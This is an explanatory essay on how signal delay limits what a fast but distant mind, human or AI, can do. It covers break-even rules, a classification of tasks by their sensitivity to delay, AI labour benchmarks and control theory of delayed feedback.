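# Fast but Far Away: Which Tasks Need Timely Contact with the World

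## Thinking speed, delay and distance

How soon a decision takes effect depends on how fast the decider thinks and how far away the decider is. A driver who sees a child step into the road starts to brake within a fraction of a second. Someone steering the same car from another continent has to wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to travel back, and thinking faster does not shorten that wait. Spacecraft operators have long faced this delay. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because some writers expect AI systems to think many times faster than people, and such systems may run in data centres far from the things people want them to control.

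In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term speed superintelligence for a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes his example of such a mind, which runs at 10,000 times the speed of a brain and watches a friend's dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. Bostrom's fast mind is in the same room as the cup. If it were on the Moon, it would receive the first picture of the fall about 1.3 seconds late. A cup takes less than half a second to fall from a table, so it would already have landed when that picture arrived.

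A remote mind is a person or AI system that makes decisions at a distance from where they take effect. Its speed factor is how many times faster it thinks than its local rival, the person or machine at the scene that could make the same decision.

### What the delay consists of

The loop delay is the time from an observation to the effect of the action based on it. It consists of the time taken by sensing, transit, thinking and acting. Sensing takes time because a camera has to take its picture or an instrument has to settle on a reading. Transit is the time signals need to travel from the scene to the mind and back. Acting takes time because a valve has to close or a lorry has to stop. Faster thought shortens only the thinking. Suppose that sensing takes 1 second, transit 3, thinking 4 and acting 2. A mind a thousand times faster cuts the loop delay from 10 seconds to just over 6, and a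 further thousandfold speed-up removes about four thousandths of a second.

Signal travel time delays both the report of a problem and the reply. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives the one-way signal time from Mars during the Curiosity rover's landing as 13 minutes 48 seconds. If the Mars Express orbiter had developed a fault at that moment, its controllers would have learned of it nearly 14 minutes later. Even if they had decided what to do instantly, their reply would have reached the orbiter 27 minutes 36 seconds after the fault.

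On Earth, distances are short enough for other causes of delay to be noticeable. O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth* divides network delay into propagation (the signal crossing the distance), transmission (putting all the message's bits onto the line), and processing and queueing at the machines along the way. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal could go from New York to Sydney and back in 160 milliseconds if a cable followed the shortest path. Over existing networks, the round trip takes 200 to 300 milliseconds. Even a short trip can be slow. In the primer's test, a message from Sunnyvale, California, went through Santa Clara, Oakland and San Jose and took 18 milliseconds to reach a Google server, enough time to cross most of the continental United States.

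### Three things that people call speed

Response latency is the time an AI model takes to answer a request. The speed factor concerns this time to one finished decision, rather than the amount of work the model does per hour. A firm with a hundred translators who each take an hour per page produces a hundred pages an hour, but a customer with one urgent page still waits an hour. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, contains a similar comparison: a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Running more copies of a model raises its hourly output but does not produce any single answer sooner unless the task can be split into parts.

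Bandwidth, the third quantity, is how much information a link carries per second. It is one of the things that determine how long a message takes to arrive. *Bandwidth and Latency*, a set of University of Delaware lecture notes, gives the delivery time as the distance divided by the signal speed, plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth, plus any queueing time. A one-gigabit file takes 1 second to enter a gigabit link and 1,000 seconds to enter a megabit link, so from the Moon it would arrive after 2.3 seconds over the first and nearly 17 minutes over the second. A thousand-bit command would take about 1.3 seconds over either.

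Engineers can add bandwidth almost at will, and have done so, but they have much less room to reduce propagation delay. Briscoe, Brunstrom and colleagues, in a survey of ways to cut delay on the internet, observe that network designers historically aimed to move as much data as possible, although latency is increasingly the bottleneck. Fibre already carries signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and O'Reilly estimates that better materials could gain at most roughly 30 per cent. In space, according to NASA's *Space Communications*, Apollo radios sent grainy black-and-white video from the Moon, and the agency planned a laser terminal for the Artemis II mission that would send ultra-high-definition video from lunar orbit. Laser signals travel no faster than radio, so the much sharper video would arrive no sooner.

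### The break-even rule

Let the local rival need a time *T* to decide. A remote mind with speed factor *s* needs *T*/*s* for the same decision, plus the round-trip transit time *D*. Both also need some time to sense, *a*, and some time to act, *b*. The local rival's loop delay is *a* + *T* + *b*, and the remote mind's is *a* + *D* + *T*/*s* + *b*. The sensing and acting times cancel, so the remote mind answers first only when *D* + *T*/*s* is less than *T*, which is the same as

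*D* < *T*(1 − 1/*s*).

The right-hand side is the thinking time that the remote mind saves. The mind saves half of *T* at a speed factor of 2, 90% at 10 and 99% at 100. It can never save more than *T*, so even an infinitely fast mind needs *D* to be less than *T*. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Going from 10 times human speed to a million times extends the distance at which the remote mind can still win by only about a ninth. When *T* is greater than *D*, solving for *s* gives the speed a remote mind needs at a given distance: *s* > *T*/(*T* − *D*).

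A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to travel through 10,000 km of fibre and back. Wibisono, in *How far away is the Moon from the Earth?*, gives an average distance of 384,400 km, so a round trip to the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. The Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers* gives a distance to Mars of 55.7 to 401 million km, or a round trip of 6.2 to 44.6 minutes at the speed of light. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated signal times along possible crew routes and found a consistent one-way maximum of about 22 minutes. NASA's one-way range of 4 to 24 minutes looks slightly too long, since the distances on the same page, 35 and 250 million miles, work out at 3.1 and 22.4 minutes.

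The table pairs each of these distances with a simple human reaction (0.25 seconds, an assumed round value), a judgement that takes the local rival 10 seconds, and an analysis that takes 24 hours. Each cell gives the speed factor the remote mind must exceed to answer first.

| Where the remote mind is | Round-trip transit | 0.25 s reaction | 10 s judgement | One-day analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
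| 10,000 km away by fibre | 0.1 s | 1.7 | 1.01 | 1.000001 |
| On the Moon | 2.6 s | loses at any speed | 1.35 | 1.00003 |
| On Mars, at its nearest | 6.2 min | loses at any speed | loses at any speed | 1.004 |
| On Mars, at its farthest | 44.6 min | loses at any speed | loses at any speed | 1.03 |

An infinitely fast mind on the Moon responds about 2.3 seconds after a person at the scene has reacted. It finishes the ten-second judgement more than 7 seconds before that person, and the day-long analysis almost a full day before. Perhaps surprisingly, a mind on Mars at its farthest has to think only about 3 per cent faster than its rival on Earth to deliver the day-long analysis first. An infinitely fast mind would finish that task second only if it were far out in the solar system. NASA puts the Voyager spacecraft more than 11 billion miles away, where a signal's round trip takes some 33 hours.

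The results in the reaction column are more sensitive to the exact delay. No two points on the Earth's surface are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a signal in an ideal fibre could travel to the far side of the planet and back in 0.2 seconds. With that delay, a mind a little over five times as fast as a person could beat human reflexes from anywhere on Earth. Over the real connection between New York and Sydney, it would need a similar speed when the round trip takes 200 milliseconds, and could not win at any speed when it takes 250 milliseconds or more. These results assume a human rival. To beat a local machine that decides in a millisecond, a remote mind of any speed would have to be within 100 km by fibre.

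The rule depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that the two decisions are equally good, but a better answer that comes second may still be worth having. Another is that both sides can sense and act equally well, but a person on the spot may notice a smell or a vibration that no camera transmits. The table also includes only propagation delay and applies only when the link is open. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and McBrayer and colleagues estimate that it disrupts communication for about 12 days on average, if signals fail within 2 degrees of the Sun. During such a gap, the local rival would finish even the one-day analysis first. A relay spacecraft placed well to the side of the Sun would restore the link, adding about five minutes each way. The round trip would then take about 55 minutes, and the remote mind would again finish the analysis first.

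The rule also assumes that the decision is a single block of thought, with one look at the scene beforehand and one action afterwards. Suppose the ten-second judgement consists of forty quarter-second steps, each of which depends on how the scene responded to the one before. The local rival still needs 10 seconds, but the infinitely fast mind on the Moon has to wait for forty round trips, which take more than 100 seconds. Both versions of the task require the same total amount of thinking, so *T* has to be the time the rival can think before it needs new feedback from the world, which may be much shorter than the time the whole task takes.

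### Static and dynamic environments

How much it matters who answers first depends on what changes in the meantime. Artificial intelligence textbooks define an agent as anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. They call an environment static if it stays the same while the agent deliberates, and dynamic if it can change. A crossword puzzle is static, while driving a taxi is dynamic because the other cars keep moving, and a driver who is still deciding has in effect chosen to do nothing. Chess with a clock falls between the two because the board stays the same while the player's time runs down.

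Whether a process counts as static or dynamic depends on the agent. A chemical process that drifts out of range in an hour is dynamic for an engineer who needs two hours to diagnose it, but practically static for a mind that needs a second. A high speed factor therefore makes much of the world nearly static while the agent thinks, but the world still changes while signals are in transit. For a mind at 10,000 times human speed, a signal's round trip between the Earth and the Moon allows about seven hours' worth of human thinking, and the longest round trip to Mars about ten months' worth. The extra thinking doesn't make news of an action's result arrive any sooner.

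An agent has to weigh the value of a better answer against the penalty for waiting. artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), illustrates this with an anytime algorithm, a program that can give its best answer so far at any moment and tends to find better ones the longer it runs. The quality of the answer rises in jumps while the penalty grows in proportion to time. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units the result, net of the penalty, is worse than a first guess made with almost no computation. According to the textbook, real penalties are rarely linear and usually depend on deadlines that the agent may not know. A remote mind also incurs the penalty during transit, before it begins to think. However, it can use its speed to find a better answer instead of an earlier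 one, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the assumption of equal quality.

### Thinking before the event

The break-even rule applies to thinking that starts after the observation, but much thinking can be done earlier. artint.info calls computation that an agent does before it has to act "offline reasoning", and computation between observing and acting "online reasoning". At the offline extreme, the agent works out in advance what to do in every situation it could meet, then only looks up the answer. An earlier edition of the textbook, in the section *Online Computation*, notes that an agent typically has much more time for offline work, but online it has the advantage of knowing the particular case it faces.

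A remote mind can avoid transit delays by reasoning offline, because the results can travel before anyone needs them. It can leave them with a local delegate, a simpler, nearby controller that acts at once on instructions prepared earlier. Large organisations already work roughly this way. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop of the American chain Target. The company as a whole decides slowly, but an employee can try to stop the thief on the spot, because the company may have spent months or years setting up the procedures and incentives that put a suitable person there.

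The number of possible situations limits how much can be prepared in advance. The textbook at artint.info points out that thirty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a billion different states of the world. A complete table of responses is therefore impractical for most real settings. Whoever writes the instructions has to group situations together, and may group some that need different responses. The textbook's delivery robot can plan its day before it sets off, but it can't plan for each person it will meet in the corridors, so it has to work out how to avoid them when they appear.

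## A classification of tasks by what delay costs them

The break-even rule compares two deciders over a single decision. Most work involves many decisions, and a delay that ruins one job may hardly affect another. A mathematician on Mars could still solve a problem that arrived half an hour late, but a cyclist who learned of each wobble half an hour late would fall. To predict which tasks a fast but distant mind would win, we therefore need to know how much delay harms performance in each.

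### Four questions about a task

How much delay matters depends first on whether all the information is available at the start. Someone proving a stated theorem or checking last year's accounts needs nothing more from the world until the answer is ready.

If the information is incomplete, the next question is how long an observation stays good enough to act on. This staleness time can vary widely within one room. *Intelligent Real-Time Problem Solving* (Erman, 1990), a workshop report, gives examples from intensive care. A patient who is cold after surgery warms to normal temperature in about eight hours, staff measure blood gases hourly, and monitors read each of a hundred other variables once a second. A ten-minute-old temperature reading is still a fair guide to how the patient is warming, but a heart rhythm reading that old is useless in an emergency.

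Many tasks also need several rounds, where a round means acting on the world and waiting for the result before choosing the next step. A baker improving a bread recipe has to bake each loaf before deciding what to change in the next. Both the number of rounds and the length of each wait affect how long the task takes.

The last question is whether a rival can act first. The baker can take another week over the recipe, but someone who waits to bid for the last concert ticket may lose it to another buyer.

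### Five classes

The answers to these questions give five classes, and delay has a different kind of cost in each.

A self-contained task has complete information at the start. Distance adds one round trip, because the problem has to travel to the mind and the answer has to travel back. That adds the same half-hour whether the job takes an hour or a year.

A modelled task, such as weather simulation, uses a model of the world that needs fresh data at intervals. Delay makes the model less accurate because each batch of readings is older when it arrives. A half-hour delay hardly affects a forecast for next week, but it makes the readings useless to airfield staff who need to know whether a thunderstorm will arrive in twenty minutes.

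Some tasks, such as laboratory research and negotiation, proceed in rounds, and each step must wait for a physical result or a person's reply. A remote mind also has to wait out the transit time each round, so a short delay can add up to a long one over many rounds.

In a tracking task, the mind tries to keep a changing system where it should be. Its corrections change what it observes next, and a correction based on an old observation may push the system the wrong way. Delay therefore reduces control, and past some limit the corrections can do more harm than good.

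In a contested task, a rival can act first and take the reward or do the damage. Delay makes no difference until it exceeds the lead over the rival, and then the full loss comes at once. For example, a one-second delay loses the auction for a bidder who would have won by half a second, but not for one who would have won by two seconds.

Some tasks fit more than one description. Two teams racing to prove the same theorem have a task that is both self-contained and contested. The most useful rule is to classify a task by whichever harm from delay becomes serious first as the mind moves further away. The winning team will probably be ahead by weeks, so half an hour of transit would rarely change the result, and the task belongs with the self-contained ones.

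The table applies the questions to a typical task from each of seven fields. The durations are rough orders of magnitude.

| Field and task | Complete at the start? | Staleness time | Rounds | Can a rival act first? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: proving a theorem | Yes | Unlimited | None | Rarely matters | Self-contained |
| Simulation: forecasting next week's weather | No | Hours | Few | No | Modelled |
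| Laboratory research: finding a better catalyst | No | Months or years | Dozens, of hours to weeks | Sometimes, by weeks | In rounds |
| Diplomacy: negotiating a treaty | No | Days | Dozens, of days | Seldom | In rounds |
| Engineering control: running a reactor | No | Seconds to minutes | Continuous | No | Tracking |
| Defence: intercepting a missile | No | Seconds or less | Few, of seconds | Yes | Contested |
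| Trading: taking a mispriced offer | No | Milliseconds or less | One | Yes | Contested |

The classification applies to individual tasks, so one field can include several classes. Delegations drafting a treaty can wait a day for the other side's comments. In a military crisis between the same governments, one may attack while the other's proposal is still on its way, which makes their diplomacy a contested task. An engineer designing a reactor works mostly with known data and models, and has to wait only for tests of materials or prototypes. Running the finished reactor is a tracking task. Even mathematical work can have time limits. Allied code-breakers in the Second World War had to keep finding new solutions to the German Enigma cipher because the Germans usually changed the settings every day.

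A single job can also combine classes. *The Challenges of Real-Time AI* (Musliner, Hendler and colleagues, 1994) describes a computer system for an intensive-care unit that would make small adjustments to a patient's respirator while working out why the patient had gone into shock. Adjusting the respirator is a tracking task. The diagnosis draws on the patient's history and the record of the operation, which don't change in the next minute, so a distant mind could do much of it. The paper also notes that an aircraft's computers do different work during take-off, cruising and landing, so anyone asking whether a remote mind could fly the aircraft would have to consider each phase separately.

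### How long a task in rounds takes

Let *H* be the total thinking time that a task would take the local rival, and let *N* be the number of rounds. Let *R* be the answering time, which is how long the world takes to produce a result after an action reaches it. It may be the time a chemical reaction takes to finish or an official takes to reply. As before, *s* is the speed factor and *D* is the round-trip transit time. The remote mind then needs

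total time = *H*/*s* + *N*(*D* + *R*).

The local rival thinks at normal speed and has almost no transit delay, so it needs *H* + *NR*.

In a hypothetical negotiation of 20 rounds, the other side needs a day to answer each proposal. A human negotiator on the spot who needs 20 days of thought in all would finish in 40 days. A mind on Mars that thinks 1,000 times faster, with a signal round trip of 30 minutes, would spend 29 minutes thinking, 10 hours on signal transit and 20 days waiting for the other side to prepare its answers, for a total of about 20.4 days. A mind a million times faster than the human would finish less than half an hour sooner.

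The next table compares the same two minds on three other invented tasks. In the connector task, someone guides a robot arm to fit a plug into a socket by making a thousand small movements and looking at the result of each.

| Task | Rounds | Thought per round | Answering time | Local human | Fast mind on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 | 30 days | None | 30 days | 73 minutes |
| Negotiation | 20 | 1 day | 1 day | 40 days | 20.4 days |
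| Crop trial | 5 | 2 days | 120 days | 610 days | 600.1 days |
| Fitting a connector | 1,000 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 17 minutes | 21 days |

The human spends all of the proof task thinking, so the fast mind wins easily. It still finishes only about 590 times sooner, because the half-hour in transit takes almost as long as its thinking. When the mind on Mars fits the connector, most of its time goes to transit, and the local human finishes far sooner. In the crop trial, both minds spend nearly all their time waiting for plants to grow, so neither speed nor distance makes much difference. The negotiation involves both thinking and waiting for answers, and the fast mind saves time only on the thinking.

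A task's regime depends on the relative sizes of *H*/*N*, *D* and *R*, not on its field. From the Moon, the same fast mind would need 52 minutes to fit the connector and would still lose to the human. From a data centre with a 20-millisecond round trip, it would finish in under 9 minutes and win.

Subtracting one total from the other gives a simple test of who finishes first. The answering time cancels, and the remote mind wins when

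*D* < (*H*/*N*)(1 − 1/*s*).

This is the break-even rule with the rival's thinking time per round in place of *T*. A slow-moving world doesn't change which mind finishes first, but it makes the lead matter less. In the crop trial, the fast mind on Mars beats the human by almost ten days, which hardly matters in a twenty-month project.

### Amdahl's law and the ceiling on speed

Computer designers know this limit from Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument behind it in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job can run *s* times faster and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

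1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. Half of the human's time in the negotiation is thinking, so *p* is 0.5 and faster thinking can at most halve the total time. The limit is a 10-fold speed-up for a job that is 90 per cent thinking, and a 100-fold speed-up for one that is 99 per cent thinking.

Distance adds a term. Let *q* be the remote mind's total transit time, *ND*, divided by the time the local rival needs for the whole job. The speed-up is then

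1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *q*).

Amdahl's original formula never gives a speed-up below 1 when *s* is greater than 1, so a faster processor never makes a program slower. With *q* included, the speed-up falls below 1 whenever *q* is greater than *p*(1 − 1/*s*). In the negotiation, *q* is about 0.01 and the speed-up is 1.96. For the connector, *q* is 1,800, so the fast mind takes about 1,800 times as long as the human.

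The formula also implies that distance matters more when laboratories and negotiating partners get faster, because transit then takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose the other side in the negotiation replaces its officials with an AI system that answers in 10 minutes rather than a day. The fast mind on Mars now finishes in about 14 hours, but an equally fast mind on Earth would need less than 4. When each answer took a day, the same distance added only 2 per cent to the total.

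### Waiting time and the number of rounds

The calculation for the negotiation assumes that the human starts thinking only after an answer arrives, but a good negotiator prepares for the likely answers while waiting. If the human could do all the thinking during the waits, the negotiation would take 20 days, and the mind on Mars would finish about 10 hours later. The remote mind finishes first only if the human still needs slightly more than half an hour of thought per round once the answer is known. Its advantage is therefore much weaker than the comparison of 40 days with 20.4 suggests. How much people can prepare in advance is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a routine trade deal and a negotiation full of surprises.

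However, the formula treats the number of rounds as fixed, and a fast mind may need fewer. Suppose it thinks ten times as much as the human would, which takes it less than five hours, and its better proposals bring agreement in 15 rounds instead of 20. It then finishes in about 15.5 days. When a task is spent mostly waiting for answers, fast thought may help mainly by producing better questions. But a chemist can't work out by thought alone the result of an experiment that existing theory doesn't predict.

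A remote mind can also give a local delegate conditional instructions, such as a second offer to make if the other side rejects the first. If each message covers two rounds of negotiation, half as many round trips to Mars are needed, but the other side still takes a day to answer each offer.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers who build real-time computer systems have long classified tasks by what happens when an answer is late, usually with three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline, such as an airbag's, causes serious harm. After a firm deadline, such as the close of an auction, the answer is worthless but does no damage. After a soft deadline, which an email to a customer usually has, the answer gradually loses value.

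Sources draw these boundaries differently. Musliner and colleagues call a domain hard when a missed deadline may cause catastrophic failure, as in nuclear power plants, aircraft control and medical monitoring. The working group in Erman used a broader definition, under which a hard constraint limits the interval in which a correct response has its desired effect. The auction bid would be hard by that definition, although a late bid hurts nobody. A planning model by the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, described in Garvey and Lesser's *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (1993), gives a missed event a value of zero rather than a penalty, which corresponds to a firm deadline.

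The workshop's definition judges timing by when an action produces its result, not by when the agent begins it, so a remote mind must count transit time towards the deadline. The workshop also separated absolute deadlines, such as saving files before a shutdown at 5 p.m., from relative ones, such as preparing weapons within thirty seconds of detecting an unknown vehicle. Distance affects the two kinds differently. An operator on Mars at its farthest who knows about the shutdown can meet the deadline by sending the command at about 4.37 p.m. The same operator cannot meet the thirty-second deadline, because news of the vehicle takes more than 22 minutes to arrive. An operator on the Moon would have about 27 seconds left after transit.

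The severity of a deadline doesn't determine a task's class. Calculating an engine burn that a spacecraft must make next Tuesday is a self-contained task with a hard deadline, and a remote mind could do it with time to spare. Keeping a greenhouse near 20 degrees is a tracking task with a soft deadline. Someone deciding where to put the mind needs to know how long the deadline is and how often it recurs. Severity matters more for deciding how much risk of lateness to accept.

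### Real-time AI in the 1990s

Artificial intelligence researchers took up these questions when their programs began to leave the laboratory. Self-contained tasks allow purely offline reasoning, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* calls pure thought. The other four classes all fall within its single category of online reasoning.

Musliner and colleagues called a system "real-time" if its designers can show that it will be fast enough, even in the worst case. They objected to the everyday use of the term to mean fast, because a database that answers in a few seconds seems immediate to a person but is useless to a machine that needs an answer in milliseconds. Meeting their definition was difficult for AI programs because many of them searched through possible solutions for an unpredictable length of time. If engineers reserved enough time for the longest possible search, they either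 couldn't fit all the tasks into the schedule or left the processor idle most of the time.

The same difficulty applies to the speed factor, which is an average. A mind that usually thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, but occasionally gets stuck for an hour, may be excellent at proofs and unfit to run a reactor. For a hard deadline, the relevant numbers are its slowest decision time and the longest signal delay. Garvey and Lesser note that real-time AI often uses a weaker standard, which requires good enough answers in time on average. That may be enough for soft deadlines and many firm ones.

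Their survey also covers how much an unknown deadline can slow a program down. Some programs, called contract algorithms, must be given their running time in advance and may return nothing if interrupted early. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that any such program can be turned into one that gives an answer whenever it is interrupted, but the new program may take up to four times as long to reach the same quality. In a contested task, the deadline depends on the rival, who is unlikely to reveal it. A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 could accept a fourfold slowdown and still think 250 times faster than a person.

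Musliner and colleagues described three ways of combining AI with real-time control: force the AI program to meet every deadline, give it reflexes that bypass its slower reasoning, or run a slow reasoner and a fast controller side by side. In the side-by-side design, the controller guarantees timely reactions, so the reasoner can plan for deadlines without having to meet them itself. Their example of a system that must keep itself safe was a planned Mars rover about 15 light-minutes from Earth, which might meet a blocked route or a sand-pit that its sensors couldn't detect directly. The side-by-side design is the main option for such distant work, because the reflexes that protect the rover have to be on the rover.

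### Measures of work that can be done remotely

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman asked a related question about jobs in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020). They used the US Department of Labor's O*NET surveys, which record what workers in each occupation do. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, it required daily work outdoors or if operating vehicles or machinery was very important to it. They found that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these accounted for 46 per cent of wages.

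The 37 per cent figure measures how many jobs can be done away from a workplace, not how many can tolerate delay. Signals between people who work from home and their colleagues take at most a few tenths of a second. A telephone adviser who works well from a spare bedroom would be almost useless on Mars, since each question and answer would take between 6 and 45 minutes plus the talking. The share of jobs that people could do from Mars is presumably much lower than 37 per cent, but the surveys don't cover how long a worker could wait for a reply.

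Recent tests of AI systems are closer to the self-contained class. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and data analysis, that had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Each AI agent received the client's brief and the necessary files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best result of 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3 per cent, and the next model had 21.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Better tools and longer time limits account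 for an unknown part of the rise.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical labour, teamwork, conversation with the client or access to the client's live services. They also excluded projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These rules make it practical to compare agents fairly, but they remove most tasks in rounds, along with tracking tasks. Each brief had to include all the information needed for the work, which is nearly the definition of a self-contained task.

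The scores are also a poor measure of speed. The Center for AI Safety allowed each agent up to 24 hours per project, so a model could pass without being much faster than the freelancer. The Center did find that models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, and that their success rate didn't fall as the human working time rose. In July, models still couldn't playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

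Even a very fast agent would save less time on an ordinary commission than on the test. Suppose a project needs 29 hours of work and four replies from a client who takes a day to send each one. The freelancer needs 125 hours, including the time spent waiting. An agent that works 100 times faster needs a little over 96 hours, a saving of 23 per cent.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. In all three, the AI system receives one set of instructions and returns one set of results. The paper concluded that high scores would show a shift towards delegating pieces of work, but not the automation of whole jobs. GDPval's designers chose occupations by how much of the work was digital. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising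 Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET, chosen because they were text-based and suitable for language models. Neither criterion separates tasks that can wait a day from tasks that need an answer in a second.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, went further towards everyday work by testing models on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, that required gathering context and using tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 per cent. Gathering context takes several steps, but a file usually opens at once, whereas a colleague may take days to reply and an experiment may take days to produce results. Such tests can show that AI systems handle a sequence of steps without showing how well they would handle long waits between them.

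### Physical presence and quick replies

Needing someone at the scene and needing a quick reply are separate requirements. Catching a falling child involves both, and proving a theorem involves neither. Planting an orchard requires someone there to dig, but the person who decides where each tree goes could take a day to answer. Interpreting a live conversation requires no physical work, but the interpreter has only a second or two to respond.

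A machine can provide the physical presence a task needs while whoever directs the work is elsewhere. If a robot can dig, an orchard's planner can live on Mars, and the work will be slow only if the planner chooses to approve every spadeful. A robot body would not help an interpreter on Mars, because the words would still take minutes to travel. The only remedy is to put enough of the interpreter's skill into a system near the speakers, which would then be doing the interpreting itself.

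This is why lists of physical and digital jobs are a poor guide to what a remote mind could do. Given a capable robot, the orchard planter's decisions could be made from much farther away than the interpreter's, yet these lists label the interpreter as remote-capable and the planter as tied to a place.

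## What control and decision theory say about delay

A correction sent from a distance is based on old information, and the situation may change again before it arrives. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by observing and correcting it, gives exact limits on how much delay such corrections can tolerate. To isolate the effect of distance, suppose that the remote mind senses, thinks and acts instantly. The loop delay *d* is then the signal's round-trip time, which is about 2.56 seconds between the Earth and the Moon.

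### Corrections that arrive late

Plus' *shower equation*, from an online mathematics magazine, uses the example of a shower whose water takes *d* seconds to respond to the tap. Let *x* be the difference between the water's temperature and the one the bather wants, and let *k* be how strongly the bather reacts. Then

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *d*).

The temperature now changes at a rate proportional to the error *d* seconds ago. With no delay, the error would fade smoothly for any positive *k*. With a delay, a bather who feels cold water keeps turning up the heat until warm water arrives, and by then the water still to come is too hot.

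How the temperature responds depends on the product *kd*, as *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out. If *kd* is at most 1/e (about 0.37), a steady initial error dies away without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the water swings between too hot and too cold, but the swings shrink. Above π/2, they grow without limit. At exactly π/2, the temperature cycles steadily, and each cycle lasts four times the delay. The bather's information is then a quarter of a cycle old, so the water is heating fastest just as it passes the right temperature.

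Only the product of *k* and the delay matters, so a controller can handle any delay by reacting gently enough. A mind on the Moon has to keep *k* below about 0.61 per second for stability, and below 0.14 to avoid overshooting. At the gentler setting, the error eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 2.56 seconds. From Mars at its farthest, the same reduction takes 44.6 minutes, which would be fast enough for a large greenhouse on a calm day but not for a shower.

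### Systems that run away

Gentle correction works only if the system stays put when nobody touches it. In an unstable system, any error grows by itself, at a rate *a*:

*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*).

The correction now has to be stronger than the growth, so *k* must exceed *a*, yet a strong correction that arrives late overshoots. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work out the longest delay that each *k* can tolerate:

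*d*ₘₐₓ = arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²).

If *a* is 1 per second, the longest tolerable delay is 0.15 seconds when *k* is 10, 0.60 seconds when *k* is 2 and 0.94 seconds when *k* is 1.1. This limit approaches 1/*a* as *k* falls towards *a*, but never reaches it. Simple delayed feedback therefore fails at every strength once *ad* reaches 1, at which point an error grows to about 2.7 times its size during the delay.

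Kunisch and Rodrigues extend this result to systems spread out in space, such as chemicals that react as they diffuse. They also cite an earlier finding that in some wave-like systems an arbitrarily small delay can make a stabilising correction destabilising. A similar limit applies when the controller acts in steps. According to *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, proportional feedback with a delay of *n* steps fails once each step multiplies the error by 1 + 1/*n*. With a ten-step delay, it fails if the error grows by 10 per cent or more per step.

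### Balancing a pendulum from the Moon

An inverted pendulum is a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the bottom, like a broom balanced on a palm. If the weight is a height *l* above the pivot, *a* is √(*g*/*l*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one metre, *a* is about 3.1 per second, so a controller that responds to the right combination of tilt and speed can tolerate a delay of up to 1/*a*, or 0.32 seconds. Tuning its responses to tilt and speed separately raises the limit to about 0.45 seconds. With either limit, someone in New York could just about balance a pendulum in Sydney, but the round trip to the Moon takes several times too long.

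Shorter pendulums fall faster. *Random walk and balancing* calculates that with a reaction delay of about 100 milliseconds, the shortest stick a person can balance is 15 cm, and adds that most people probably can't balance an ordinary pen on a fingertip. The minimum length rises with the square of the delay, so a simple controller on the Moon could balance a stick on Earth only if the stick were nearly 100 metres long.

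A controller can do better by predicting where the pendulum will be when the command takes effect, rather than responding to where it was. The predictor that Kunisch and Rodrigues use multiplies the latest estimate by e^(*ad*), to allow for growth during the delay, and then adds the effect of commands already on their way. With a perfect model, an exact measurement and no new disturbances, the prediction is correct for any delay, so *ad* no longer has to be less than 1.

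However, the predictor multiplies any error in the estimate by e^(*ad*). For the one-metre pendulum, this factor is about 1.4 over a delay of 0.1 seconds and about 3,000 over the Moon's 2.56 seconds. Over the shortest round trip to Mars, the factor has more than 500 digits.

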